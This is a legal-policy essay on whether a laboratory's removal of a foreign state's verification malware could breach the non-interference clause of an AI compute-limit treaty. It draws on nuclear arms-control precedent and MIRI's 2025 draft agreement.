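# Whether Expelling Foreign Intruders from AI Networks Could Breach a Treaty's Ban on Interfering with Verification

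## Verification by intelligence collection, and the question it raises for AI

States that sign an arms control treaty need a way to check whether the other side is complying. Since 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have done much of this checking with their own spy satellites and other intelligence collection, and in several nuclear treaties they promised not to interfere with each other's efforts. At least one proposal for a treaty on artificial intelligence adopts this arrangement and adds hacking to the means of verification. Under such a treaty, a laboratory that expels foreign hackers from its network, as any laboratory with valuable secrets tries to do, might put its own government in breach.

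Suppose a treaty between states A and B caps the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. A's intelligence service has hidden a program in the computers of a laboratory in B. The program sends A copies of the logs from a large training run, and A learns from them that the run is staying under the cap. The laboratory's engineers find the program but don't know who wrote it or what it is for. They delete it, change the passwords it had collected, and fix the flaw that let it in. Has B broken the treaty?

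Read literally, the treaty may prohibit what B did, because A was checking compliance and B stopped it. But B's engineers did nothing unusual, and if they had left the flaw alone, the next intruder might have targeted the model itself. Hardly anyone has written about this exact conflict, so an answer has to be inferred mostly from the nuclear treaties and from how people defend networks.

### What the nuclear treaties protected

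Diplomats use the term "national technical means" of verification (NTM) for a state's own intelligence collection when it is used to check that another state is keeping a treaty. Satellites are the main example. In a paper for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space, Gleason and Riesbeck (2020) describe satellites that photograph missiles and aircraft or image them by radar, pick up electronic signals, or detect the heat of a missile launch. Sensors on the ground, on aircraft or underwater may count too. Gleason and Riesbeck don't mention breaking into computers.

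Gleason and Riesbeck also report that no arms control treaty or negotiating record has ever defined the term. Washington and Moscow preferred to keep it vague to protect their sources and methods, stay free to choose their means, leave a would-be cheat unsure of what the other side could see, and leave room for new technology. Since neither government would identify the satellites it used to verify treaties, each ended up treating all of the other's military and intelligence satellites as off limits. The last reason matters for AI because a government that wanted the old words to cover hacking could argue that the negotiators left the term open for new technology, though nothing in Gleason and Riesbeck's account suggests that the negotiators had break-ins in mind.

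The protection has three parts, which the two powers repeated with small changes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to New START, the 2010 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each party promised to use its NTM consistently with generally recognized principles of international law (the lawfulness condition) and not to interfere with the other's NTM operating on those terms (the non-interference duty). Each also promised not to impede verification by NTM through what the 1972 treaty calls "deliberate concealment measures" (the concealment ban), as quoted in Michael Krepon's 2010 essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

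B's first defence against A would rest on the lawfulness condition. B would argue that A's program was never protected because A broke into a company's computers on B's soil. Lawyers disagree about whether peacetime spying of this kind breaks international law, and B's argument would be weaker if the AI treaty named hacking as a proper means of verification.

Naming a means of spying in a treaty legitimizes its use for verification but can leave its other uses in dispute. Gleason and Riesbeck recount that in 1962 the Soviet Union gave the United Nations a draft declaration condemning the use of satellites to gather intelligence over foreign territory. Ten years later it signed the ABM Treaty and so accepted such flights for checking compliance, though it may never have accepted them for anything else. Some Soviet officials went on objecting to American spy satellites into the late 1970s,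 and in 1979 a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Institute of State and Law argued that the flights became unlawful once they gathered intelligence beyond what the treaty required. A treaty that listed hacking would probably legitimize it for verification in the same way, but the 1979 objection would be harder to answer, because a program used to read training logs can also copy other data.

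### Watching from outside and reading from inside

Describing what happened in B's laboratory requires four more terms. Cyber collection is gathering information by entering another party's computers or networks without permission, which is what A did. Patching is fixing a software flaw for every user of the system, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Eviction is removing a particular intruder's access, tools and stolen credentials from a network. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

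B's engineers evicted A by deleting the program and changing the passwords, and they also patched the flaw. A's diplomats would find it easier to complain about the eviction, because it was aimed at A's own tool. The patch wasn't aimed at anyone in particular, and often it would have come from a software company that sends the same fix to customers all over the world, quite possibly including the laboratories in A.

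A program inside an AI network gets its information in a different way from a satellite's camera, and that difference causes most of the difficulty in treating the two alike.

A satellite observes from outside, and what it can see depends on its orbit, its instruments, the weather and the budget of the state that launched it. B can mend its fences, change its locks and rebuild its computer networks, and the satellite will photograph the same missile silos the next day. To interfere, B would have to deliberately jam or blind the satellite, which it has little reason to do in peacetime. The non-interference duty therefore placed very little burden on the nuclear powers' everyday operations, since it ruled out some hostile acts but no routine maintenance or security work.

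(A satellite does need something from B, namely that B not put a roof over everything. That is what the concealment ban is for. States can also go further and help. Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a proposal for verifying nuclear limits from orbit, has each side open its silo doors when the other's satellites pass over. But a state that opens a door at an agreed hour knows what it is showing, and to whom.)

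Cyber collection takes place inside B's system and lasts only while that system has a weakness A can use, such as an unpatched flaw, a stolen password, a badly configured server or an employee who takes bribes. Once B fixes the weakness, A loses its view or has to break in again. A careful intruder, though, arranges several ways back in, so one patch may not dislodge it. Each of those ways is still a weakness, and B's engineers are employed to find weaknesses. Under a literal non-interference duty, they would have to stop looking for them or leave the ones they found unfixed.

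B also can't leave a flaw open for A alone. Anyone who discovers it can use it, including a criminal gang or a third state that never signed the treaty and wants the model weights. The vagueness that worked well for the nuclear powers makes this problem worse. B could leave all of A's satellites alone without knowing which ones were verifying the treaty, but it can't do the same for every unidentified program on its network. A is unlikely to tell B which program belongs to A, for the usual reasons of secrecy.

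Signals interception falls somewhere between the two. The antenna is outside, but it yields much less information if the sender encrypts the signals. The distinction between outside and inside therefore isn't entirely clear, and the nuclear powers faced a version of this problem long before it arose for AI.

A might go inside because satellites can't show most of what it needs to know about an AI data centre. They show much more about nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists argues that satellites can count silos, mobile launchers at their bases, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, and that building silos on a large scale in secret is now close to impossible. However, even if a missile's nose cone is opened for them, satellites can count the warheads but can't tell a real one from a decoy. An AI data centre is just as hard to hide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*,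 points out that a large training cluster is an industrial plant, with power, cooling and thousands of chips. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs, and it looks much the same from above whichever of them it is running. Daley writes that to learn whether a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips there are, how the operator has connected them, how hard they are working, what traffic passes between them and what the workload is. Most of this information can be found only inside the building.

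Daley favours cooperation over hacking. He imagines a US-Chinese agreement in which each side declares any training run above a set size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed technical body would check them and ask for access when something looked wrong. Daley warns that even under such an agreement, information that proves compliance also exposes secrets, such as how fast a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. States that fear this exposure will release less, which creates more doubt and leads to demands for more access. He therefore proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected side can verify what the monitor collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would hold against a hostile state.

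Cyber collection has no such filter, so A takes whatever its program can reach. B learns what A took only if it catches the program, and may not even then. Daley concedes that safeguards agreed between the parties can't limit what their intelligence services infer from other sources. A clause protecting cyber collection would go further, because it would also require B to tolerate the collection.

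### Where the treaties and talks stand in late 2026

No government appears to have signed an AI treaty that protects national technical means (NTM), whether or not they include hacking. In August 2026, Daley still treated a limited US-Chinese deal on monitoring as hypothetical. The closest text is a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. Its draft agreement on superintelligence, from November 2025, lists "cyber" among NTM.

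*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on September 25, 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited President Donald Trump in Washington. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI. The dialogue was to meet again by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) presents both governments' statements. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the statements otherwise match closely. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to incidents, and neither passage mentions verification.

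Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for joint work against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. That promise would be hard to verify from outside, and the public accounts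 describe no method for doing so.

Russia joined China and the United States for a separate summit in Shenzhen on the same day. A week earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The summit produced no such commitment. Its declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The last includes a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but the text does not mention AI, verification or NTM.

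The old model lost its main legal basis when New START expired on February 5, 2026, ending the treaty's non-interference duty. *Nukes Without Limits*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, warns that if something now disturbs or blinds an early warning satellite, analysts may suspect that an attack has begun. President Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the treaty's central limits for one more year, but Trump did not take him up on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). That offer, as the association describes it, concerned the limits on weapons and would not obviously have preserved the non-interference duty. Satellites still have some protection under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests in space, though Gleason and Riesbeck consider it much less explicit. That protection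 would not cover a program on a laboratory's server.

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which caps underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, may still ban interference with NTM. Krepon pointed out that it has the same language on NTM and renews itself every five years unless one side gives at least six months' notice. It entered into force in December 1990, so it last came up for renewal in December 2025, two months before New START ran out. If neither government gave notice, the United States and Russia still owe each other a duty of non-interference, at least for NTM that check the test limit. Gleason and Riesbeck called New START's ban the only legally binding one left between the two powers, and their list of treaties with such a clause leaves out the 1974 treaty. Krepon quotes the renewal terms, so he seems to be right about the text. It would take a statement from one of the governments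 to settle whether both still regard the treaty as in force.

Arms control specialists want to restore the duty. The Council on Foreign Relations piece lists a continued agreement not to interfere with NTM among its priorities for new US-Russian talks, and the Federation of American Scientists bases its proposal on the same principle. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, written after the Shenzhen summit, notes that China has barely any agreements with the United States on reducing nuclear risk. A non-interference duty in a US-Chinese AI treaty would therefore probably be the first ever in force between the two countries, and they would lack the shared practice through which Washington and Moscow learned what the words covered.

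## How a draft AI agreement would protect cyber collection

If the United States and China signed a non-interference duty without any shared practice to guide its interpretation, their lawyers would have to argue mostly from the wording. The closest thing to such wording for AI is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that make up training) and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². This cap is similar to the one A was checking when it hid a program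 in B's laboratory.

Scher and colleagues call the draft an illustration and expect governments to renegotiate it, so it shouldn't be read as though a foreign ministry had weighed every word. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same clauses on NTM. It acknowledges that its writers are neither policymakers nor "well-versed in international law". The wording still matters because people who draft treaties borrow from older texts, as MIRI did, and a loosely chosen word could be copied into later treaties.

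### From "cyber" to a duty not to evict

Article II defines national technical means (NTM) as "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities", but only when parties employ them "for verification consistent with this Agreement". Article X requires each party to use its NTM in keeping with generally recognized principles of international law. Each party also promises not to "interfere with" other parties' NTM operating on those terms, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". Scher and colleagues borrowed this language from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The nuclear treaties never defined NTM, so the list in Article II is new, including the word "cyber".

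The draft has no clause on evicting intruders. A would have to infer a duty not to evict, and the inference needs five premises:

1. A's program is a "cyber" capability, so it counts as NTM.
2. A uses the program to verify the agreement, and does so consistently with the agreement.
3. A's break-in is consistent with generally recognized principles of international law.
4. Deleting the program and changing the passwords it had collected interferes with it.
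5. The engineers' acts count as acts of B, the state that made the promise.

If all five hold, B broke Article X and should have left the program running.

Interference is the easiest point for A to argue. The draft doesn't define "interfere", but deleting a working program clearly interferes with it in the ordinary sense of the word. A's lawyers would also argue that B's reasons don't matter, because the concealment ban covers only "deliberate" measures and the non-interference duty doesn't use that word. They could cite a note in which Scher and colleagues hope to give each side assurance while "not at all hampering pre-existing efforts at intelligence gathering". MIRI's *Summary*, an informal digest of the draft, describes Article X as encouraging signatories to contribute to verification and obliging them not to interfere with it. It mentions no exception for network defence.

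Patching is harder to treat as a breach of the clause. The non-interference duty protects NTM that are "operating", and if B fixes a flaw before A has used it, A has nothing operating through that flaw. A could complain only about a patch that shut out a program already in place.

A's weakest premise may be that the engineers' acts count as B's. When Scher and colleagues want their draft to cover private companies, they say so explicitly. Article IV bars each party from conducting oversized training runs or permitting "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them, and Article VIII treats prohibited research the same way. The non-interference duty, however, binds only "each Party". B could reply that it never promised to restrain a private laboratory, and international law doesn't generally hold a state responsible for what a company does on its own initiative. That defence would weaken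 if B's law required laboratories to expel intruders, and it would fail if B's security services had asked the laboratory to remove the program or if B's government ran the laboratory. Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states will be involved in the major future AI projects.

### Passages that pull the other way

B would argue that a program goes beyond verification and loses its protection if it can copy model weights or sends the laboratory's training data back to A. Under the second half of the definition, a program counts as NTM only if A uses it for verification "consistent with this Agreement", and other articles show what the agreement protects. Under Article IV, inspectors at a training facility may not remove storage devices or data. Under Article XIII, parties get no access to models they did not train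 unless the owner grants it.

The argument is good but has gaps. The rule on removing data applies to inspectors, and A could say it was never meant for its spies. The version on the book's website doesn't have that rule. The rule on models appears in an article about tests by the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement day to day. It also may conflict with two other provisions. Article IV requires a party to give the agency copies of a model from monitored training runs when the agency asks for them, and Article X requires the agency to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering. Read literally, those provisions might give each country the other's models. Lawyers would probably let the specific rule in Article XIII override the general one on sharing, but the drafters seem not to have noticed the conflict.

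There is also some doubt about whether "cyber" includes breaking into networks. The list in Article II ends with "other remote-sensing capabilities", which implies that everything before it is a kind of remote sensing. In their note on precedent for Article X, Scher and colleagues describe NTM as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, and leave cyber out. On this reading, "cyber" would cover watching networks from outside, for example by scanning for servers exposed to the internet or measuring how much traffic flows to a site. A program planted inside B's network isn't remote sensing in the usual sense, even if someone planted it from far away.

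The appendix on locating AI chips supports the same reading. It covers eleven methods, including satellites, supply-chain records, power monitoring, interviews and whistleblowers, but not hacking. Scher and colleagues also reject cross-border sting operations as a tool of international verification because they raise "significant sovereignty concerns", and a secret break-in would surely raise similar ones. They also suggest bundling location-tracking firmware with essential security patches, so that chip owners have a reason to install it. They evidently expect owners to keep patching. This suggestion concerns chips rather than laboratory servers, but it would be odd to use security patches to encourage owners to install verification firmware under a treaty that treated fixing a vulnerability as interference.

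### Three ways to read the promise

States settle arguments like these with the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party, and the United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of its object and purpose. The context includes the rest of the text, the preamble and any annexes. The interpreter also considers other international law that binds the parties and how they have applied the treaty since it was made, though a new treaty has no such history. Under Article 32, the interpreter may use the negotiating record to confirm a meaning, or to determine it where Article 31 leaves it obscure or leads to a result that is "manifestly absurd or unreasonable".

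MIRI's notes would carry little weight under these rules unless the governments adopted them, but they are evidence of what the drafters intended.

**On one reading, every eviction is a breach.** The operative text favours this reading because it doesn't qualify "interfere". The agreement's purpose also supports it. According to the preamble, the agreement's stability depends on the parties' ability to verify compliance, and A's own intelligence may be the only check that B can't block. Under the draft, a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. If A and B are those two, B can veto an inspection of its own site.

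To comply, B would have to leave both A's program and a thief's alone, because its engineers can't tell them apart. That comes close to the kind of unreasonable result Article 32 describes. It would also work against the treaty's purpose, because the draft is meant to stop AI development by outsiders as well as by its parties. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models that exceeded the training limit as of mid-2025, and the draft would let their owners keep running them. If a state outside the agreement stole the weights of an unreleased one, it could run and modify the model without monitoring.

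If hacking counts as protected verification, the agreement could also restrict research on detecting intruders. Article VIII restricts research that would "undermine verification of compliance", and on this reading better detection software would do that. The article's examples concern training methods and chips, and nobody at MIRI appears to have intended it to cover security research.

**Only an eviction meant to hide a violation is a breach.** This reading fits the ban's purpose better. B's engineers deleted a program they couldn't identify while the training run stayed under the cap, and they misled no one about anything the treaty limits. A laboratory that removed the same program the night before starting an illegal run would be in breach.

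However, this reading requires words that the draft doesn't contain. The drafters put "deliberate" in the concealment ban but not in the non-interference duty, and an interpreter usually assumes that such a difference is meaningful. If both promises required an intention to hide, the non-interference duty would add little to the concealment ban. The reading would also excuse too much. Suppose B knows that A's program is only there to verify, and removes it because B dislikes being spied on. B has no violation to hide, but it has knowingly shut down A's means of verification, which a promise not to interfere would seem to forbid. Similarly, a state that blinded a satellite could hardly defend itself by proving that it had otherwise complied with the treaty.

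B can argue in two ways that no eviction is a breach. The first is that a break-in never satisfies the lawfulness condition, so A's program was never protected. The second is that "cyber" means remote sensing and so doesn't include implants (programs hidden inside someone else's system). The second argument is stronger as a matter of drafting because it gives the word "cyber" some effect.

The draft's own wording counts against reading "cyber" in Article II as covering only observation of networks from the outside. Article XII uses the phrase "cyber operations" for sabotaging AI development, and such sabotage usually involves breaking into someone's network. If "cyber" includes break-ins in Article XII, A can ask why it would exclude them in Article II. Most intelligence officers would also take their cyber capabilities to include breaking into networks.

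None of the three claims is fully right. The claim that every eviction is a breach is closest to the words of the promise, but only if "cyber" includes break-ins and the program does nothing except verify. Those conditions exclude many evictions. If A's program could copy model weights, B would have a reasonable argument that the draft never protected it. If the program could only read the logs that show a run's size, A would have the somewhat stronger argument from the text, at least where B's government ordered the eviction and the break-in was lawful.

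The draft leaves out most of what B's engineers would need to know. It has no rule for a program used first for verification and later for theft, no way to distinguish the two uses, and no provision on whether B must have known whose program it was. Requiring such knowledge might be the most natural limit, since a state can't sensibly promise to leave alone something it has no way to recognise. But that would mean amending the draft, which currently requires neither knowledge nor bad intent for a breach.

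A's appeal to purpose is also weaker when the program sits in a declared facility. The draft requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10²² operations. It also requires continuous verification of chip use in declared facilities, which may include cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared computations to confirm that they match. A program inside such a facility would partly duplicate what A already gets openly, while from one at an undeclared site A could learn something it had no other way to learn.

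### One implant, two articles

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft gives B another reason to distrust A's program. It allows a party to take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement's main limits, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency they must follow sanctions and other milder steps. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent Stuxnet, the malicious software, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010.

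The access that lets A read training logs may also let it sabotage the training run. A could install a program for verification under Article X and keep it in reserve for sabotage under Article XII. The definition of NTM covers only verification, but the two uses may be indistinguishable on B's server. The draft leaves open whether a program loses its protection if its owner also intends to use it for sabotage. B couldn't determine that intent by inspecting the code, since an intruder who can install one tool can usually install another later.

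Article XII bars B from taking reprisals against a Protective Action that meets its conditions, but not from defending its network against one. So B might be free to remove a tool that A was using for sabotage, yet be required to leave the same tool alone when A was using it to verify. This difference is very unlikely to be intentional.

An eviction would not by itself entitle A to attack, because the violations that justify Protective Actions do not include breaches of Article X, which contains the non-interference duty. A would have to argue that the eviction was evidence of a more serious violation, such as a secret training run. The Executive Council, however, may recommend Protective Actions after finding any violation of the agreement.

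Such a finding against B would be difficult to get because the Council appears to need consensus. If the United States and China are still the only members, B itself would have to agree that it broke the treaty. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Council has fifteen members and decides most matters by majority, so the others could find B in breach over its objection. The clause is therefore more dangerous to a defender in that version, though the wording is nearly identical. Under MIRI's later draft, where each of the two powers has a veto, a dispute over an eviction would more likely end in a stalemate, with each government acting on its own reading of the treaty.

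### How other proposals treat hacking

Whether NTM include cyber collection is less settled than MIRI's list might suggest. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation each needs. It defines NTM broadly, as methods a state can use without the approval of the state it suspects, and lists five: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It does not list hacking, although hacking would easily meet its definition.

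Wasil and colleagues mention espionage once, when they suggest that a state could estimate a data centre's computing power from electricity grid records "obtained via espionage". They don't specify the kind of espionage, which could be hacking a utility or bribing a clerk. They also conclude that NTM have a limited ability to detect violations at the level of software. Programs inside a laboratory's computers would be well placed to detect such violations, so Wasil and colleagues probably didn't have hacking into those computers in mind.

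Wasil and colleagues discuss non-interference in one sentence, which says that commitments like those in the START nuclear treaties could make remote sensing more effective. They don't extend the idea to the other four methods or discuss what the watched state may do in its own defence. These omissions matter because some of the evasion techniques in their tables can also be ordinary business practice. They write that a state might get around whistleblowers by using secrecy measures or keeping its organisation small, and get around inspections of AI developers by concealing code or intellectual property. Laboratories already do most of these things to keep their work from competitors. The paper offers no test for telling evasion from ordinary business.

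Peter Barnett worked on both that paper and the MIRI draft, and Aaron Scher worked on both the MIRI draft and the study with Thiergart. So the three proposals are better evidence of how one group's thinking developed than of wider agreement on what NTM should include.

Scher and Thiergart ask instead how a state could let others check its AI work without giving away its secrets. Most of the methods in their executive summary depend on access that the inspected state grants or hardware that it accepts. Inspectors might count chips on site, chips might report their own location, or a verifier might repeat part of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. These methods appeal to the inspected state because it knows what it is revealing. It wouldn't know this with whistleblower programs, which Scher and Thiergart also expect to be effective and which need neither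 the state's permission nor special hardware. The summary doesn't include hacking among its methods, and it lists securing model weights against theft among the work that has to begin early.

They also make security part of the verification. To monitor how a state uses a trained model, they suggest using strong protections to keep the weights inside a known data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. The scheme works only if no copy gets out, because anyone could run a stolen copy elsewhere, unmonitored. A state that relied on it would want the other side to find and close every hidden way into the data centre's computers, including any its own intelligence service had made.

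## What counted as interference in the nuclear treaties

Scher and colleagues took their non-interference duty from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. When the United States and the Soviet Union first made that promise, they understood it mainly as a ban on attacking each other's satellites. Nothing in the text suggests that either government had considered what would happen if one side hid a listening device on the other's soil and the other side found and removed it.

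### The clause of 1972

On May 26, 1972, the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and the SALT I *Interim Agreement*, which roughly froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the ABM Treaty was the first to forbid parties from interfering with each other's NTM. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three paragraphs.

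The three paragraphs set out the lawfulness condition, the non-interference duty and the concealment ban, in that order. The second paragraph protects only NTM "operating in accordance with paragraph 1", so a sensor loses its protection if its owner uses it unlawfully. The third bans only "deliberate" concealment, and the ban "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

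In practice that limit mostly concerned the covered halls where the Soviet Union built submarines, which it didn't have to open to American satellites. The United States seems to have worried that the Soviet Union would also cover later stages of the work. Six days before the signing, the American delegation made a statement, headed "Covered Facilities", that stressed the importance of Article V for "fitting out or berthing submarines", which happens after the hull has left the hall. The negotiating record lists this as a unilateral statement, so it is evidence of the American position but doesn't show that the Soviet Union accepted it.

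The 1972 sentence limits only the concealment ban, which is what "This obligation" refers to, and not the non-interference duty in the paragraph above. B could argue that a treaty with the same wording lets laboratories go on patching flaws and evicting intruders, since they already do both. But the sentence protects only "current" practices, and defenders have to change their methods whenever attackers do. A laboratory that adopted a better way of finding intruders after signature couldn't rely on it.

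B's engineers didn't know whose program they were deleting, and another part of the ABM Treaty bears on whether that matters. Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission to handle compliance questions and ambiguous situations, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *ABM Treaty*. One of the commission's listed tasks was to consider "unintended interference" with NTM. The Interim Agreement used the same commission.

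The phrase "unintended interference" implies that a party can interfere without meaning to, so A could argue that B's ignorance is no defence. B could reply that the negotiators expected accidents and wanted the parties to discuss them instead of treating them as violations. B's argument is probably stronger, since the treaty lists unintended interference separately from questions of compliance. But it would only help B the first time, because once A had told the commission that the program was its own, B's engineers could no longer delete the next copy by accident.

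### Attacking a sensor and hiding from it

The US government explained the non-interference duty in nearly the same words for three later treaties: START I (1991), the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (1996) and New START (2010). *Article IV*, its official analysis of the test-ban treaty's verification rules, states that a party "cannot destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere with" NTM that another party uses lawfully. Blinding a satellite means dazzling its camera, such as with a laser, and jamming means drowning a signal in radio noise. These are all forms of active interference, in which one side does something to the other side's instrument.

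Hiding is passive denial. A state puts a roof over a missile or throws a net over its launcher, and the satellite overhead works perfectly but records nothing useful. The nuclear treaties dealt with hiding under the concealment ban, and they tolerated a good deal of it. (Encrypting the radio data from a missile test was harder to classify, and the two governments argued about it for years.)

B's engineers deleted A's program, which looks like destroying a sensor. They also changed the passwords and fixed the flaw, which looks more like hiding something from a sensor. The difference matters under the 1972 wording, because a party that hid something could say that the concealment wasn't deliberate or that it was an existing industrial practice, while a party that attacked a sensor had neither defence.

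The old categories fit AI badly, though, because A's program runs on B's own machines. An engineer who wipes an infected server and reinstalls everything from a clean copy also destroys the program, possibly without knowing it was there.

When American officials explained these treaties, their examples of NTM were also systems that can monitor a country from beyond its borders. They listed reconnaissance satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations, such as the American radar on Shemya Island in Alaska.

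Governments negotiated separately for the right to place people or instruments inside the other side's territory. *START I*, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, covers NTM in Article IX and puts inspections and the continuous monitoring of missile factories in Article XI, with detailed procedures in a protocol. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* relies on a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, and each station is owned and operated by the state that hosts it or takes responsibility for it. So negotiators seem to have thought of NTM as something a state does from outside another country, and to have thought that collection inside that country needs its consent. A could fairly object that this is only a pattern, since no treaty defines NTM and none of these clauses requires the instrument to stay abroad.

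### Exceptions for missile bases and sensitive sites

Even routine work could start a dispute. From 1973, American crews upgrading Minuteman missile silos put large shelters over them. The Soviet Union objected that this was deliberate concealment. The United States replied that the shelters kept the weather out, but it made them smaller in 1977.

START I dropped the word "deliberate" from the concealment ban, so a party could breach it without intending to hide anything. This made the exceptions more important. The ban does not apply to "cover or concealment practices at ICBM [intercontinental ballistic missile] bases and deployment areas" or to "environmental shelters" for the weapons. It does apply at test ranges, where each side wanted a clear view of the other's new missiles.

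New START kept the exceptions for missile bases and shelters, and Washington explained that banning these facilities would disrupt normal operations. A laboratory would make much the same argument against a ban on network security. New START also didn't limit where mobile launchers could go after leaving their bases. American officials considered mobile missiles stabilizing because they could survive an attack. So the parties accepted some hiding because it made both of them safer, even though it meant their satellites could lose track of a few launchers.

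None of this helps B defend the deletion. The exceptions in START I and New START limit only the concealment ban, as the sentence about construction practices did in 1972. Neither treaty has an exception to the non-interference duty, perhaps because the negotiators saw no legitimate reason to blind a satellite.

The test-ban treaty has something close to a security exception, and unlike the earlier exceptions, it applies to the duty not to interfere itself. Article IV(6) forbids parties to interfere with national technical means of verification "without prejudice" to their right to protect "sensitive installations, activities or locations not related to this Treaty". Article IV(7) adds a right to take measures to protect sensitive installations and to prevent the disclosure of unrelated confidential information. *Article IV* gives the American reading, which is that the duty not to interfere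 doesn't stop a state from protecting sensitive places or information unrelated to the treaty.

The words "not related to this Treaty", though, would make the exception harder for an AI laboratory to rely on. A party to the test ban could protect a code-breaking centre without much argument, because the centre has nothing to do with whether anyone has set off a nuclear bomb. But if a treaty caps the computation used for training, the training cluster is directly related to it. Copied word for word into such a treaty, the exception would protect the laboratory's payroll system more clearly than the server where A hid its program.

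B could still invoke the exception against a program that can reach the model weights, since a treaty that limits only computation does not concern what a model has learned. The exception would be of little help against a program that can read only the logs.

Nobody has tested the exception in a real dispute, because the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The text is still evidence that governments negotiating over NTM were willing to include a right to protect secrets alongside a promise not to interfere.

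### Whether a break-in can be lawful

All these promises and exceptions matter only if A's program met the lawfulness condition. If it didn't, B's engineers could delete what they liked.

When the United States explained this condition in START I, it gave a state's right not to have its airspace violated as an example of such a principle. The treaty therefore protects a satellite that passes over B in orbit, but not a spy plane that crosses B's border. B could presumably force the plane down without interfering with NTM in the treaty's sense. A program inside B's network looks more like the plane than the satellite. But states agreed long ago that each controls its own airspace, and they haven't agreed on an equivalent rule for computer networks.

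The test ban is more explicit about this condition. Article IV(5) lets parties use information from NTM on the usual condition that they obtain it lawfully, but it also names "respect for the sovereignty of States" as one of the principles they must observe. According to *Article IV*, the added words came from states with reservations about allowing NTM at all. Some feared that countries with better equipment would use it in a discriminatory way. The United States held that the addition changed nothing, because respect for sovereignty was already a generally recognized principle.

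B could cite that view against American hackers. If the condition always included respect for sovereignty, then the ABM Treaty's version requires that respect, and so would any AI treaty that copied it. American lawyers would probably answer that sovereignty is a general idea behind many specific rules, none of which prohibits one state from reading files on another state's computers.

Governments disagree about whether that answer is right. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three camps. The first includes France and the African Union, which speaks for 55 states. They hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer networks on foreign territory violates sovereignty, even if it does no damage. Austria's 2024 position extends this to industrial espionage. On this view, A's program was unlawful from the start, so evicting it would not be a breach.

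Most Western governments and the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of international law in cyberspace, take a second view. They treat sovereignty as a legal rule but find a violation only where an operation causes physical damage, stops something from working or interferes with inherently governmental functions. A program that quietly copies logs does none of these, so B couldn't show that A had violated its sovereignty. The lawfulness condition would then be no obstacle to A, and B's eviction of the program might count as interference.

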